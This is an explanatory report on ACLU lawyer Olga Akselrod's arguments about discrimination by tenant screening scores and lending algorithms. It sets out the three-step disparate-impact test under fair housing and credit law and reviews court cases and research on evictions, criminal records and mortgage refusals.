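# Olga Akselrod and the ACLU on tenant screening, lending algorithms and fair housing and credit law

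## Who Olga Akselrod is, what she has written, and the legal test her argument relies on

Olga Akselrod is a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US non-profit that brings lawsuits and lobbies governments over civil rights. She is Senior Counsel in its Racial Justice Program and leads the ACLU's work on algorithmic discrimination (discrimination through software) in employment and other economic opportunities. According to her biography on the ACLU website, she joined in December 2019 and has also worked there on policing and on unjust fines and fees. Before that, she spent 13 years at the Innocence Project, which tries to clear wrongly convicted people. Early in her career, she held a fellowship at the law firm Fried Frank and then at the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, where she was Assistant Counsel.

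American landlords and lenders regularly rely on software to judge applicants. A screening company computes a tenant screening score, a number or recommendation based on an applicant's credit, court and rental records. Automated underwriting software decides or recommends whether to grant a loan and on what terms. Akselrod and the ACLU argue that using such systems can violate anti-discrimination law even if nobody who built or bought them meant to exclude anyone. Whether it does in a particular case depends largely on one legal test and on who has to prove each part of it.

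### What she wrote, what she signed and what the ACLU filed

Akselrod herself has written little about housing and credit. Her ACLU page lists seven articles, none of them only about renting or borrowing. Two are about hiring, more than any other topic, and much of a third is about job advertisements.

Akselrod wrote one article on her own that covers both tenant screening and lending algorithms, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Deepen Racial and Economic Inequities* (2021). In January 2022, she and Linda Morris of the ACLU Women's Rights Project published a second article, on how Facebook and its advertisers choose who sees ads for housing, jobs and credit. They object to letting housing advertisers pick their audience by zip code, which they call "a clear proxy for race", meaning a data field that stands in for race.

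Akselrod signed one regulatory filing about credit, the Lawyers' Committee and ACLU's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2025), a comment dated December 15, 2025 to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending. She was one of nine signers, and the two contacts it lists are other lawyers. It is fair to treat its positions as hers because she signed it, but the document doesn't show which passages, if any, she drafted.

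Akselrod had a smaller documented role in a July 2021 letter to the White House science office. *Proposals for the Biden Administration to Address Technology's Role in Discrimination*, by Yu, Rieke and Duarte, reproduces the letter, which 27 organisations signed and which lists Akselrod as one of two contacts for questions. Three memos, on hiring, housing and financial services, accompanied the letter. According to a note, not every signatory endorsed every recommendation in the memos, and being listed as a contact does not show that Akselrod wrote them.

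Other ACLU documents on the subject are best cited as the organisation's work. The ACLU (2023) sent a comment on tenant screening to the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees the government-sponsored mortgage companies. The comment mentions the work of the Racial Justice Program, but being a member of that program does not make Akselrod an author of the comment. In February 2026 the ACLU and the Impact Fund, a non-profit that supports civil rights litigation, wrote to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). Seven people signed their letter, *HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), including two from the ACLU's racial justice staff, but Akselrod did not.

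### The argument of the 2021 article

Akselrod published her article on July 13, 2021, to coincide with the letter to the Biden White House. She starts with the economic case for AI (higher productivity, growth and new jobs) and asks who would benefit. She argues that people who already face discrimination stand to lose, because bias gets into these systems at several points.

One is the outcome that developers tell a system to predict. Akselrod gives this a single sentence, but an example may help. Suppose a screening company trains a model to predict eviction filings, which record landlords' decisions to go to court. If landlords go to court sooner against Black tenants than against white tenants who owe the same rent, then even a model that predicts filings perfectly will overstate the risk of renting to Black applicants. Better data on filings would not fix this, because the problem is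 the choice of what to predict.

Discrimination can also enter through the data. Akselrod writes that tenant screening systems draw on court records that are "notoriously full of errors", and on eviction and criminal histories that reflect long-standing racial disparities in housing and policing. As a result, she argues, landlords turn away people who could pay the rent. The errors and the disparities are separate problems. An error in a court record wrongs the person it concerns, whatever their race. Correcting such errors would not remove the effects of unequal policing, because even an accurate arrest record can carry those effects into a rental decision.

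She also finds bias in how companies design, develop and use the systems. A landlord who buys a reasonable score but sets a needlessly high cut-off adds bias that was not in the data. She thinks the technology industry makes this worse by employing too few people who understand the potential harms.

The article is advocacy and contains no measurements of its own. Its boldest claim is that AI has worsened discriminatory practices rather than helping to remove them. Showing this would require comparing the software with the loan officers and letting agents whose judgement it replaced, which Akselrod does not do. She says that AI tools led lenders to overcharge people of colour "by millions", but does not explain how the sum was calculated. A legal claim does not need the historical comparison, because it depends on whether a practice does unjustified harm now and whether a better alternative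 was available.

Her other main point was that, as of summer 2021, federal agencies had not taken the steps needed to make AI systems accountable to the people they affect or to ensure that the systems complied with civil rights law. Some agencies acted later. For example, the Justice Department and HUD filed a statement in *Louis v. SafeRent*, a lawsuit over a tenant score, to explain how housing law applies to such software.

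Akselrod does not name a legal theory in the article. But none of the routes to discrimination she describes requires intent, so a claimant would most likely need a theory that does not require proof of intent.

### Two statutes and two kinds of discrimination

The Fair Housing Act of 1968, which HUD administers, prohibits discrimination in the sale, rental and financing of homes based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in any kind of credit, from a mortgage to a car loan, and its protected characteristics include marital status and age. The CFPB now issues the rules that implement ECOA, known as Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve Board used to issue. The Fair Housing Act covers a tenant turned down for a flat, ECOA covers a person refused a credit card, and both cover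 a person refused a mortgage.

Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a landlord tells a screening company to mark down Black applicants. Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, whatever the intent behind it. The Lawyers' Committee and ACLU give the example of some creditors who once required applicants to have a telephone listed in their own name, at a time when married couples listed theirs under the husband's. The rule did not mention sex, and a woman refused credit under it would have found it very hard to prove that anyone meant to exclude women.

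Software makes discriminatory motive even harder to prove. Developers can leave race out of a model but include fields that correlate closely with it, and there may be no memo or remark from which to infer a motive. Disparate impact is therefore the more important legal theory for most complaints about scores.

Federal agencies are now removing disparate-impact liability from their regulations. Regulation B had contained an "effects test", its name for this liability, since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*. The CFPB has removed the test, effective July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. HUD (2026) proposed in January to delete its own disparate-impact rule. HUD (2026) still described that deletion as a proposal in a further notice scheduled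 for publication on August 10.

### The three steps and who must prove what

HUD's rule is section 100.500 of title 24 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Discriminatory effect prohibited*. The text in the eCFR, the government's online edition, was current to July 9, 2026. HUD adopted these steps in 2013, replaced them in 2020 with a narrower version that a federal court blocked before it took effect, and restored them in 2023.

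At step one, the claimant must prove that a particular practice "caused or predictably will cause a discriminatory effect", so they need not wait for the harm to happen. A practice has a discriminatory effect if it falls more heavily on a protected group or if it creates or reinforces segregated housing. HUD (2013) called success at this step a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough that the other side has to answer it.

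At step two, the burden shifts to the landlord or lender to prove that the practice is necessary to achieve one or more "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interests". The justification must be supported by evidence and cannot be hypothetical or speculative. A defendant who fails to prove this loses without the court having to consider alternatives.

If the defendant succeeds, the burden returns to the person complaining at step three. That person can still win by proving that another practice would serve the same interests with a less discriminatory effect. Lawyers call such a practice a less discriminatory alternative.

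The allocation is the same whether HUD brings a charge in its own administrative process or a plaintiff sues in court. The steps do not provide a defence to disparate treatment. A landlord who chose a cut-off to keep Black tenants out cannot avoid liability by showing that the cut-off also served a business purpose.

The three-step order of proof rests on HUD's rule and lower-court decisions, because the Supreme Court has not set one. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Court held that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Texas had also asked which standards and burdens of proof should apply, but the Court declined to consider that question (HUD 2023).

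### An invented example

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a landlord with many buildings accepts any applicant whose tenant screening score reaches a fixed cut-off. Over a year, 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply. A second screening model also takes account of housing vouchers, which are public subsidies that pay part of a tenant's rent. The same share of approved tenants later miss rent under each model.

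| Method | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Black approval rate divided by white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score cut-off | 700 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.71 |
| Model that counts vouchers | 710 of 1,000 | 620 of 1,000 | 0.87 |

Step one uses only the first row. The approval rates are 70% and 50%, a ratio of 0.71. With groups this large, chance is not a serious explanation, because the gap of 20 percentage points is about nine times its standard error, the typical size of a gap that luck alone would produce. If each group had only ten applicants, with seven and five approved, the ratio would be the same, but chance could easily explain the gap. HUD's rule sets no ratio at which a disparity becomes unlawful. US agencies that enforce employment law use four-fifths, or 0.80, as a rule of thumb for hiring. The ratio here is below that, but the rule of thumb does not bind a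 court in a housing case.

The size of the gap also depends on what is counted. The cut-off turns away 500 Black applicants and 300 white ones, so the ratio of refusals is 1.67. The claimant must also show that the cut-off caused the gap. If a separate income rule accounted for most of the landlord's refusals, the claimant would be challenging the wrong practice.

At step two the landlord will say that the cut-off protects rent collection. That is plainly a legitimate interest, but nothing in the table shows that the cut-off is necessary to protect it. The landlord would need evidence that people just below the cut-off miss rent noticeably more often than people just above it, and a reason for not setting it 30 points lower. The screening company's claim in a brochure that its scores predict "tenant risk" would be weak evidence.

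For step three, the claimant presents the second row. The voucher model approves 120 more Black applicants and 10 more white ones, narrows the gap from 20 points to 9, and leaves the rate of missed rent unchanged. The alternative only has to be less discriminatory, so it doesn't have to close the gap entirely. Voucher holders don't have to be a protected group under the rule, and they aren't one, because the claim is about race and the vouchers explain how the score produces the disparity.

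A competent defence would question who measured "the same rate of missed rent", and on which tenants. The landlord never housed most of the extra people whom the second model approves, so their payment record may be an estimate. The landlord might also argue that the score serves another interest that the voucher model does not account for, such as preventing damage to the property.

### Who has to prove the alternative

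The comment Akselrod signed departs from HUD's rule on this step. The Lawyers' Committee and ACLU write that creditors must be able to show both a substantial, legitimate reason for a policy and "that there is no less discriminatory alternative available". Under HUD's rule, the person complaining must prove that such an alternative exists.

Part of the explanation may be that the comment concerns ECOA, a different statute. HUD's own rule also lends itself to that reading. It defines a legally sufficient justification as having two elements, the second being the absence of a better alternative, and the eCFR text assigns them to different parties only further down. Courts have also varied, and the ACLU and Impact Fund cite *Langlois v. Abington Housing Authority*, an appeals court decision from 2000, as placing the burden on the alternative with the defendant.

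Still, the comment's version looks hard to defend as a general statement of the law, even for credit. The Lawyers' Committee and ACLU quote a congressional report that says courts should follow two employment cases when applying ECOA, "especially with respect to the allocations of burdens of proof". In one of them, *Albemarle Paper Company v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court used the same order of proof that HUD uses, leaving it to the complaining party to show that another test would serve the employer's interest without a similar racial effect.

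This difference could decide a case if, for example, nobody had tested how the voucher model affects missed rent. The landlord would lose on the comment's account for not ruling out the alternative, but the claimant would lose at step three of HUD's rule for not proving that it worked. A claimant should therefore plan to build and test the alternative, which usually means getting the applicants' data and the details of the score from the companies that have them.

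## Checking a tenant screening system for discrimination

To get the details of a score, a claimant first has to know what to ask for. In its July 2023 comment to the FHFA, which does not name Akselrod, the ACLU described how screening companies turn a rental application into a score and what can go wrong.

### From the application to the score

A screening company first searches court, credit and rental records for entries that match the applicant. Mistakes are likely because court records rarely include Social Security numbers and some lack a full date of birth. The Consumer Data Industry Association (2023), which represents credit bureaus and screening companies, described these gaps in a filing to the CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection regulator. The ACLU lists the errors that reach landlords: records of people with similar names, cases that a court has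 sealed (closed to the public) or expunged (erased), missing case outcomes and misclassified offences.

A claimant should ask for the raw records behind the report, the company's rule for matching records to applicants, and its procedure for removing sealed cases. The cases that should be missing from a report vary by state. *Dismantling the "Scarlet E"* (2025), a law review article, describes the laws on tenant screening and eviction records as limited. One example it gives is mandatory sealing of eviction cases that name a child.

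Dismissed evictions need a separate check because the record may be accurate. Nikita Smith's landlord filed an eviction case against her in 2012, but they reached an agreement and she stayed in her home. Three years later, Wasatch Property Management told her it would never accept her as a tenant because of that filing, according to the ACLU's *Nikita Smith v. Wasatch Property Management, Inc. et al* (2017). The ACLU and three other organisations sued on her behalf, and the case settled in her favour. A landlord can apply a blanket rule like Wasatch's without an algorithm, but a score can apply the same rule less visibly by taking off points for any filing.

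The next check is what the system predicts. The ACLU objects that algorithms often treat an arrest as a proxy for "likelihood to compromise safety in housing". Police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, so a system that uses arrests this way will overstate the danger from Black applicants. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HUD told landlords that they could never justify excluding people over arrests alone.

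The Consumer Data Industry Association gives a different account, in which scores predict whether a tenant will default, how long they will stay, or whether they will end up in debt collection or eviction. It says criminal records are not usually part of the score, and that companies sort them by age, type and severity in a separate "decision grid". If so, the ACLU's objection to arrests applies mainly to the grid, and a claimant may have to challenge two products with different justifications. A landlord who defends either one as a safety measure may struggle to find supporting evidence. An article on HUD User, the housing department's research site, found no research on tenant screening that assessed the risk of harm to other tenants or to the property.

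The claimant also needs to know whose records the model was trained on. The ACLU gives the example of a system trained on "successful tenant" profiles that all belong to men in one income bracket, which would favour applicants like them. The data leave out people whom landlords never housed. If earlier screening turned away nearly everyone with an eviction filing, the company has little evidence of how those applicants would have behaved as tenants. Regulators asked what companies do to make their training data representative, and the Consumer Data Industry Association answered that property managers do not generally keep demographic information. A claimant may therefore have to estimate applicants' race from names and addresses.

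Finally, the company sends the landlord a result. TechEquity Collaborative's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024) surveyed 400 landlords in California, and almost two-thirds had received reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation. Landlords sometimes receive nothing else, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Digital Denials*. The Consumer Data Industry Association says that landlords always have access to the full report, but that many prefer not to show it to front-line staff. The person who refuses an applicant may therefore see only "User Criteria Not Met", and a manager with access to the records may never open them. It is worth finding out who looked at the records before the refusal.

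Some experimental evidence suggests that landlords defer to screening results. In *Which Information Matters*, So (2022) showed simulated screening reports to self-identified US landlords on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They tended to apply blanket rules and to treat an eviction filing as a completed eviction. On average, they also showed automation bias, meaning that the scores and risk assessments swayed their judgement. The participants were not choosing real tenants, and So relied on their word that they were landlords. Still, Smith faced the same confusion of a filing with an eviction.

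### The racial gap in eviction filings

The ACLU has evidence for step one of a claim about eviction screening, but it has not always reported that evidence accurately. In its 2023 comment, it correctly said that landlords in 17 of 36 states filed for eviction against Black women at two or more times the rate for white renters. In its 2026 comment to HUD, it said that landlords filed against Black renters at "more than twice the rate" for white renters on average, but the analysis cited in both comments, by Sophie Beiers, Sandra Park and Linda Morris, gives the average as "nearly twice". A claimant should therefore cite the original analysis, which also appears as the ACLU of Florida's *Clearing the Record*.

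The analysts used court records from 2012 to 2016 compiled by the Eviction Lab, a research group. The records covered 1,196 counties with 37.5% of US renters, but many counties lacked some of the years. The records did not include race or sex, so they estimated both from names and addresses. The included counties had more white residents and lower eviction rates than those left out. These limits matter less for a national picture than for a lawsuit, where the relevant group is the people who might apply to one landlord. In a few states, including Georgia and Delaware, the eviction filing rate was slightly higher for white renters than for Black women.

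Beiers, Park and Morris also report that Black women in Massachusetts had nearly 300 dismissed filings per 10,000 renters, against fewer than 100 for white renters. They say Black women can lose housing over cases "even when they won". But a dismissal is not always a win, since a landlord may drop a case because the tenant has paid. Most of the gap in dismissals comes from the number of filings, since landlords filed just under 500 cases per 10,000 Black women and 200 per 10,000 white women, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1.

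The figures from *Smith v. Wasatch* also need careful reading. The ACLU said that in King County, Washington, Black tenants were nearly four times as likely as white tenants to face an eviction filing, and Black women more than five times as likely. The second ratio compares Black women with households headed by white men, according to the ACLU of Washington's *Tenant Challenges Landlord Screening Policy That Discriminates Against African-American Women*. The 2023 comment instead compares them with their "white counterparts", which most readers would take to mean white women. An ACLU lawyer gave the ratio as "more than four times" in KUOW's *Why eviction notices hurt black women, especially in King County* (2017).

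The City of Seattle's *Losing Home* (2018) separately supports the general finding. It reports that 31.2% of tenants in eviction filings were Black, 4.5 times what the city's demographics would predict, which implies a baseline of about 7%. If that baseline covers all residents rather than just renters, the 4.5 figure overstates the gap among renters, because Black households are more likely to rent.

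None of these figures accounts for how much rent the tenants owed. This omission matters less at step one than at step two, when the landlord has to justify using the records.

### What criminal records predict

The best evidence on criminal records comes from *Success in Housing* (Warren, 2019), a Wilder Research study of 10,509 Minnesota households that lived in buildings run by four non-profit landlords between 2010 and 2017. In 28% of the households, at least one adult had a criminal conviction before moving in. Warren counted an outcome as negative if the household left because of a lease violation, non-payment or a similar problem, or left without notice. She adjusted for factors such as age, income, household type and rent subsidy.

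Eleven of 15 offence categories had no statistically significant effect. Comparable households without a conviction would have had a negative outcome 17% of the time, and the other four categories raised that by these amounts:

| Offence | Increase in negative outcomes |
|---|---|
| Major drug offences | 9 percentage points |
| Property offences | 6 percentage points |
| Assault | 5 percentage points |
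| Fraud | 4 percentage points |

The results for drugs and assault were significant only at a loose 10% threshold. Testing 15 categories at that threshold would produce one or two apparent effects by chance. Timing also mattered, as Warren found no significant effect from misdemeanours more than two years old or felonies more than five years old.

This is strong evidence against a lifetime ban, but the ACLU overstates it by writing that criminal history "is not a predictor of housing success". Felony convictions in the two years before moving in raised the risk by 10 points. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't prove that an offence has no effect. The estimate for "other violent offences" was about as large as that for fraud, but it was less certain because fewer households had such convictions. However, Warren could not adjust for mental illness, addiction or housing history,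 and thinks this probably made criminal records look more harmful than they are.

Wilder Research's *Criminal Background's Impact on Housing Success* covers only tenants whom landlords had already accepted, and about half of the households lived in buildings with extensive support services. It cautions that its results may not apply to renters generally. The study also doesn't help prove a racial disparity. Black people made up 51% of the members of households with a criminal record and 59% of the members of other households, the reverse of what the ACLU's argument would predict for applicants. The landlords' earlier screening may explain this, so a claimant would need data on rejected applicants.

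### Louis v. SafeRent

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher that would have paid much of the rent. The management company refused her because of her score from SafeRent, a tenant screening company. She offered references showing 16 years of rent payments, but the management company told her it did not accept appeals. She and others sued, arguing that SafeRent gave too much weight to credit history and debts unrelated to rent while ignoring the voucher, and that this disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants.

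Ignoring vouchers may also make a screening model less accurate. Warren found that each extra $100 of monthly rent subsidy lowered the chance of a negative outcome by one percentage point. The Consumer Data Industry Association replies that vouchers can arrive late, and that tenants can lose their eligibility and still have to pay for utilities and food. Those are reasons to measure how voucher holders actually pay, but they don't justify scoring these tenants as if they had to cover the whole rent themselves.

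SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because it did not make housing decisions. In January 2023, the Justice Department and HUD filed a statement of interest, a brief the government files in a case to which it is not a party. They argued that the Act can apply to screening companies as well as landlords. That July, the court let the fair housing claims against SafeRent go ahead.

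The parties settled, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million, including legal fees, and admitted no wrongdoing. It also agreed that for five years, in many cases, it would not score voucher holders or make recommendations about them unless an outside organisation acceptable to the plaintiffs had validated the score. Later claimants might use the settlement as a model for the changes they request, but no court decided whether the score was discriminatory. The ACLU did not represent the plaintiffs.

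### Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic

Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her flat in Connecticut after an accident left him severely disabled. In 2016 the building's manager refused because CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic product, had reported a "disqualifying" criminal record. The report did not show the manager's on-site staff that the record was a 2014 shoplifting charge, which the authorities later dropped. Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic under the Fair Housing Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates companies that sell reports on consumers.

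After a trial, the court ruled on July 20, 2023 that CoreLogic was not liable under the Fair Housing Act. The court found that CoreLogic had not made the housing unavailable, because the landlord's side had chosen which types of record CrimSAFE should flag and had made the decision about Mikhail. The credit-reporting claim concerned CoreLogic's own duty to let people see their files, so it did not depend on who made that decision. On that claim, the court held that the company had wilfully failed to make it possible to request the report.

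The ACLU did not represent these plaintiffs either. Its FHFA comment cites the ruling only for the credit-reporting part, in a footnote that does not mention that the fair housing claim failed. The case was appealed to the Second Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, so anyone relying on the 2023 ruling should check its later history.

CoreLogic and SafeRent raised similar defences, but their products differed. CoreLogic's CrimSAFE applied categories the landlord selected, whereas SafeRent designed a score and decided how to weight its factors. A screening company will find it harder to blame the landlord for a formula the landlord cannot see or change. A claimant should therefore get the contract and the software settings early, and would be wise to sue the landlord as well. The contract alone should not settle who was responsible. According to the Consumer Data Industry Association,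 contracts typically say that the screening company makes no decision, even when it applies the landlord's criteria itself.

### What the ACLU asks of landlords and how the industry answers

The ACLU asked the FHFA to impose new rules on rental buildings financed through the government-sponsored mortgage companies. In its filing, the industry answered different questions, posed by other regulators, but addressed most of the same issues.

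| The ACLU's proposal | The Consumer Data Industry Association's position |
|---|---|
| No refusal based on a screening company's score or recommendation | Landlords make the decisions and regularly override recommendations |
| Landlords obtain detailed records and judge applicants themselves | Landlords already have access to the full report |
| Individual assessment of anything that counts against an applicant | Some landlords fear that exceptions make their decisions less consistent |
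| Written reasons for a refusal, with all the underlying records | Written reasons would help applicants, but standard wording should protect companies from lawsuits |
| Instructions for correcting errors and appealing | Screening companies investigate disputed records; reconsidering the application is up to the landlord |
| Screening criteria disclosed before any fee | Advance notice would be helpful |

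The two sides are fairly close on notice and written reasons. They disagree most about individual assessment and about which records landlords may use. The ACLU would bar landlords from using arrests, eviction filings, and sealed or expunged records. For anything else, landlords would have to show a significant link to bad housing outcomes.

The industry's best argument is that landlords with less information may discriminate more. The Consumer Data Industry Association cites a survey in which 41% of landlords with one to five units relied on "gut feelings". It also cites a study of employers who stopped asking job applicants about criminal records. Before the change, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants, and afterwards they received 43% more. Landlords might react the same way, and the association interprets a 2022 working paper on rental applications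 as showing that they do.

That is a serious objection to banning whole categories of records, but it does not apply to the ACLU's other proposals, most of which would give landlords and applicants more information. A landlord can also assess people individually without relying on instinct, for example by writing down in advance which explanations will count and asking every applicant for them.

### Whether the records predict missed rent

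Neither side has shown much about whether criminal records predict missed rent. In Warren's study, only 217 households, or 2%, left because of non-payment, and Warren did not analyse them separately. Most of the negative outcomes were behavioural lease violations. The industry relies on studies of released prisoners, including one in which police rearrested 83% of former state prisoners within nine years. Those studies measure arrests rather than missed rent, and former prisoners are a small and unusual share of people with criminal records. Most households with a record in Warren's study had only misdemeanours.

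The industry has a better argument about evictions. The Consumer Data Industry Association says landlords file only as a last resort, because a case is expensive, and that a filing usually means the tenant missed rent. *Smith v. Wasatch* shows that a filing need not end in an eviction, and some landlords file routinely to collect late rent. Research that So cites links almost half of filings to landlords who file repeatedly against the same tenants. Upturn's *How to Seal Eviction Records* (2022) argues that the records mainly reflect landlords' behaviour and incentives. But when a landlord files to collect late rent, the tenant has usually paid late. Such a filing may help predict late payment but greatly exaggerate the risk of a serious loss.

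The industry's main statistic comes from TransUnion, a credit bureau that sells screening scores. TransUnion found in 2016 that evicted residents had nearly three times as many earlier eviction and rental-debt records as other residents. That figure doesn't measure how many people with a record are later evicted. If, for example, 50 of 1,000 tenants are later evicted, and 30% of those 50 have an earlier record compared with 10% of the other 950, then 110 tenants have a record and 15 of them are evicted. Their risk is 14%, against about 4% for tenants without a record, so a record does help predict eviction. But a landlord who refused everyone with a record would turn away about six tenants who would not have been evicted for each one who would.

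The ACLU offers no comparable evidence. It tells the FHFA that eviction and criminal records have "no basis in predicting negative housing outcomes", but the only outcome study it describes is Warren's, which did not cover earlier evictions. Research on sealing eviction records may eventually help. In a working paper on how public eviction records affect tenants, Ortuzar notes that sealing laws create the variation needed for a causal study but also restrict access to the data.

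The industry's evidence on accuracy is weak too. The Consumer Data Industry Association reports that consumers questioned the content of only 0.35% of one company's reports. But applicants cannot dispute a report they never see, and the association says very few reports contain an eviction or criminal record. The error rate among reports that do contain one would be more useful.

Screening companies could answer much of this with their own data. They could compare the later rent payments of accepted tenants with and without an old filing, at similar incomes and rents, and report the results separately for voucher holders. According to the Consumer Data Industry Association, outside experts already audit some scores, but the companies keep the audits confidential because they want to protect trade secrets and fear lawsuits. A landlord who has to prove that a score is necessary will need to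 persuade the company to release that evidence.

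## Checking credit scores, lending models and credit advertising for discrimination

Outsiders can check mortgage lenders for discrimination more easily than they can check landlords. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, most US mortgage lenders report their applications to the government, including the applicant's race, and the government publishes much of the data. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) counted more than 17 million applications in the 2019 data. No comparable data exists for credit cards or personal loans, so researchers usually need a company's cooperation and have to estimate applicants' race.

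Discrimination can affect who gets a loan, what they pay for it, and who hears about the offer. A lender can discriminate in one of these ways but not another, so a claimant should decide early which one the complaint is about.

### How a model that never sees race can produce a racial gap

Desktop Underwriter, owned by the government-sponsored mortgage company Fannie Mae, is the most widely used automated underwriting system for US mortgages. It cannot use race or neighbourhood, but it does use late payments, debts in collection, deposit size and cash reserves, among other things. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) found in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that Black mortgage applicants in 2018 and 2019 had credit scores about 40 points lower than white applicants on average. A model that relies on credit history will therefore tend to approve them less often than white applicants.

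Missing information causes a different problem, because it can lead lenders to refuse people who would repay. Black and Latino consumers are less likely to have a credit score, according to the ACLU's *Addressing Technology’s Role in Financial Services Discrimination* (2021), a memo from seven organisations that does not name Akselrod. Suppose that in each of two groups, 90 of every 100 applicants would repay, and a lender approves only people whose chance of repaying is at least 95% according to its model. In the first group, applicants have long credit histories, and the model identifies 80 who meet that threshold. In the second, the files are almost empty, so the model gives everyone the same 90% chance and the lender refuses all 100. The model is right on average about both groups, but the lender has refused 90 people in the second group who would have repaid.

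Better data could help reduce discrimination. In 2018 and 2019, Desktop Underwriter did not count rent payments, so paying rent on time for ten years did not improve an applicant's rating. The ACLU's memo favours adding bank-account data on income and spending, if consumers volunteer it. It warns against using online searches, social media or the college someone attended, which can easily become proxies for protected characteristics.

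Past decisions can also distort a model. If developers train it to imitate earlier approvals, it will reproduce the preferences of the loan officers who made them. Training it on repayment records avoids this but, as in tenant screening, those records leave out the people who were turned away. They are also affected by the price of the earlier loan, because a borrower who was charged too much is more likely to fall behind.

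Goel (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large US online lending platform whose model excluded race and sex. Loans to men and to Black borrowers earned lower profits than loans to others, which suggests that those borrowers got relatively good prices. This happened because the model was poorly calibrated: it overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. The profit comparison covers only loans that the platform made, so there could still be a racial gap in approvals. Still, the finding suggests that a model that excludes race does not always overcharge Black borrowers.

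### Who gets a mortgage

Martinez's analysis for The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, covered 2.4 million applications for conventional mortgages, which the government does not insure. It accounted for 17 variables, including income, debt payments as a share of income, and the loan as a share of the property's value. Martinez reported that lenders were 80% more likely to refuse Black applicants than similar white applicants. The figure was 70% for Native American applicants, 50% for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, and 40% for Latino applicants.

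These percentages are somewhat too high, because the method compares odds (refusals divided by approvals) rather than the share of people refused. For example, Martinez also reported that lenders were nearly 46 times as likely to refuse the most indebted applicants as those with healthy debt ratios. But lenders refused roughly 10% of white applicants with healthy ratios, and 46 times that rate would be over 100%, which is impossible. If lenders refuse 8% of white applicants, odds 1.8 times as high mean that they refuse 13.5% of similar Black applicants, which is about 70% more and still a large gap.

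Lenders had a more serious objection. The Mortgage Bankers Association complained in its *MBA Statement on The Markup’s ‘Flawed Analysis’ of Mortgage Lending* that the analysis left out credit scores, credit history and government-backed loans. The American Bankers Association accepted that disparities existed but said the public data could not explain them, News 12 reported. Martinez could not include credit scores because the government collects them but withholds them for privacy reasons. He cited a survey in which almost 60% of bankers worried most about high debt ratios and only 10% about low scores. The survey does not answer the objection, since scores can matter a great deal without being most bankers' greatest worry. Rohit Chopra, then the head of the CFPB, nevertheless cited the 80% figure and criticised the industry's response, according to The Markup's *Markup Investigation Cited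 by Officials in Announcing New Mortgage Discrimination Enforcement* (2021).

Bhutta and colleagues, economists in the Federal Reserve System, had access to the confidential data. They studied nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, including government-backed loans, with each applicant's credit score and the recommendation from the underwriting software. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The gap shrank as the economists accounted for more information:

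| What the comparison accounts for | Black-white gap in refusals | Hispanic-white gap in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| The software's recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Also credit score, debts, deposit, income, lender and other factors | 2 points | 1 point |

A similar study of lending in the early 1990s had found an unexplained gap of about 8 points. Even the remaining 2 points may not all be discrimination, because the data lacked details such as cash reserves. The lenders that were strictest with white applicants had the largest unexplained gaps, and the most lenient had almost none, as one would expect if strict lenders were reacting to risks missing from the data. These results measure unequal treatment by lenders much better than The Markup's do.

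They do not clear the software, though. If lenders had followed its recommendations, the gap between Black and white applicants would still have been about 9 points. Controlling for either the recommendation or the credit score removes that gap from the comparison. This makes sense for Bhutta and colleagues, who set out to test only for disparate treatment. In a disparate-impact claim against the software, the claimant would use the 9-point gap as evidence at step one, and the lender would use the score's predictive value as part of its defence at step two.

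It is also impossible to separate the software's effect from the lender's in The Markup's data. The Markup headlined its main story "The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms", but Martinez knew only which underwriting system a lender had used, not what the system recommended.

Claimants can also challenge lenders' departures from the software's recommendations. Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders were more likely to overrule a favourable recommendation when the applicant belonged to a minority, and more likely to overrule an unfavourable one when the applicant was white. Many lenders set tougher standards than the software, even though the government bears most of the risk of default. A lender could defend such standards by pointing out that stricter lenders' loans performed better than expected.

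Removing people from the process can reduce disparities. Howell (2023) studied the Paycheck Protection Program, the government's pandemic loans to small businesses, in which lenders decided whom to serve but took no credit risk. Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, and conventional banks lent more to these firms after automating their processing. This is only limited evidence against Akselrod's general claim that AI has worsened discrimination, because automating paperwork is different from scoring risk.

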